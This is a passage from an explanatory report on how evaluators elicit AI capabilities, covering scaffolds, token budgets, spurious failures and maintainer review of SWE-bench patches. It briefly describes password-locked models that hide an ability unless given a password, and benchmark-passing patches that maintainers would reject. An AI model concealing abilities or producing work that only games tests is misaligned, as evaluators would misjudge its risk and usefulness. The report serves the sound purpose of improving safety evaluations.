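The guidelines let evaluators either fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is riskier because it can overstate the model's score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and 20 of its failures are spurious. Counting all 20 as successes gives 60%, but if the model would have solved only half of them without the fault, the correct score is 50%. Rerunning the tasks avoids most of this error.

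METR acknowledges that mistakes in sorting can make the final estimate too high or too low. It based the categories on experience and had not tested them experimentally when it published the guidelines.

A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks may mean that the evaluators have overfitted the scaffold. Large swings between runs of the same task may point to a fault or an ambiguous instruction. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't find that ability without the password, they could miss one in a real model too.

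Reading transcripts takes much more work than calculating a pass rate, but a pass rate cannot show why a run failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes how the institute increasingly uses transcripts to check its claims about models. In its guidelines, METR asks for a written explanation of every test run that scores below full marks, and a third party can review these explanations.

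### An early measurement

An early experiment by METR (2024) suggested that training matters more than the scaffold. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's training after the initial text-prediction stage raised the score from 5% to 30%.

METR then improved the scaffold with better prompts and more tools. The final version also generated eight possible actions at each step, and a model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

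The comparison may overstate the effect of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model. It may also understate what a scaffold can add, since METR tried a limited set of techniques. Neither result is strong evidence about current models, which have had far more training as agents.

### Raising the budget

A token budget that is too small can hide a capability even when the scaffold works well. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also supplied a compaction tool for these long runs.

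Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5 to 6 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. An evaluator who tested this model with only 2 million tokens could conclude that it was safely below a threshold it would cross with more.

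Later work extended the test to other fields. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. Extra tokens probably help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code.

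The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon, which requires success on 80% of tasks, from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

More tokens do not always improve performance. In METR's tests, Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed with four times the tokens. But a lack of improvement does not prove that a model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test setup can prevent a model from using more compute. For example, extra tokens are useless if the scaffold stops the run when the context window is full. Evaluators therefore need to vary the budget and the scaffold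 together.

Irregular suggests tracking the cost per solved task, including failed attempts. This cost usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra spending goes to runs that fail anyway. AISI recommends the low point to avoid overspending. That makes sense for routine work, but it is a poor stopping point for a safety test because the success rate can still be rising there, and an attacker may pay more than the lowest cost per success. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

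### Trying several scaffolds

METR's guidelines tell evaluators to use the best version of the agent they have, which they can choose on the development tasks.

Testing many complete scaffolds is expensive, so evaluators can instead use one scaffold that offers tools familiar to different models. Epoch AI gives every model a command line, an editor in Anthropic's format and a patch tool in OpenAI's format. This should reduce the disadvantage of an unfamiliar interface, although other parts of the scaffold may still suit some models better than others. Epoch AI also publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex.

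How far evaluators should search depends on which attackers they are worried about. AISI's protocol accounts for differences in attackers' knowledge, skill and computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to extrapolate its elicitation effort to the resources of such actors. The assessment gives the company 75% on this criterion, partly because the company does not specify what resources it assumes they have. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the evaluators did not search far enough.

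### When a high score overstates usefulness

A scaffold tuned to pass a benchmark's tests may produce work that people would not accept. In March 2026, METR examined how large the gap between passing tests and being accepted can be on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

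The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or failed to fix the bug. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests.

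METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, and better prompts might have solved many of the style problems. The patches also came from a single scaffold, so the study did not measure whether tuning a scaffold widens the gap. Maintainers could test this by reviewing patches from the same model in a plain scaffold and in one tuned to SWE-bench. If the tuned scaffold raised the pass rate but not the approval rate, its gain would be specific to the benchmark.
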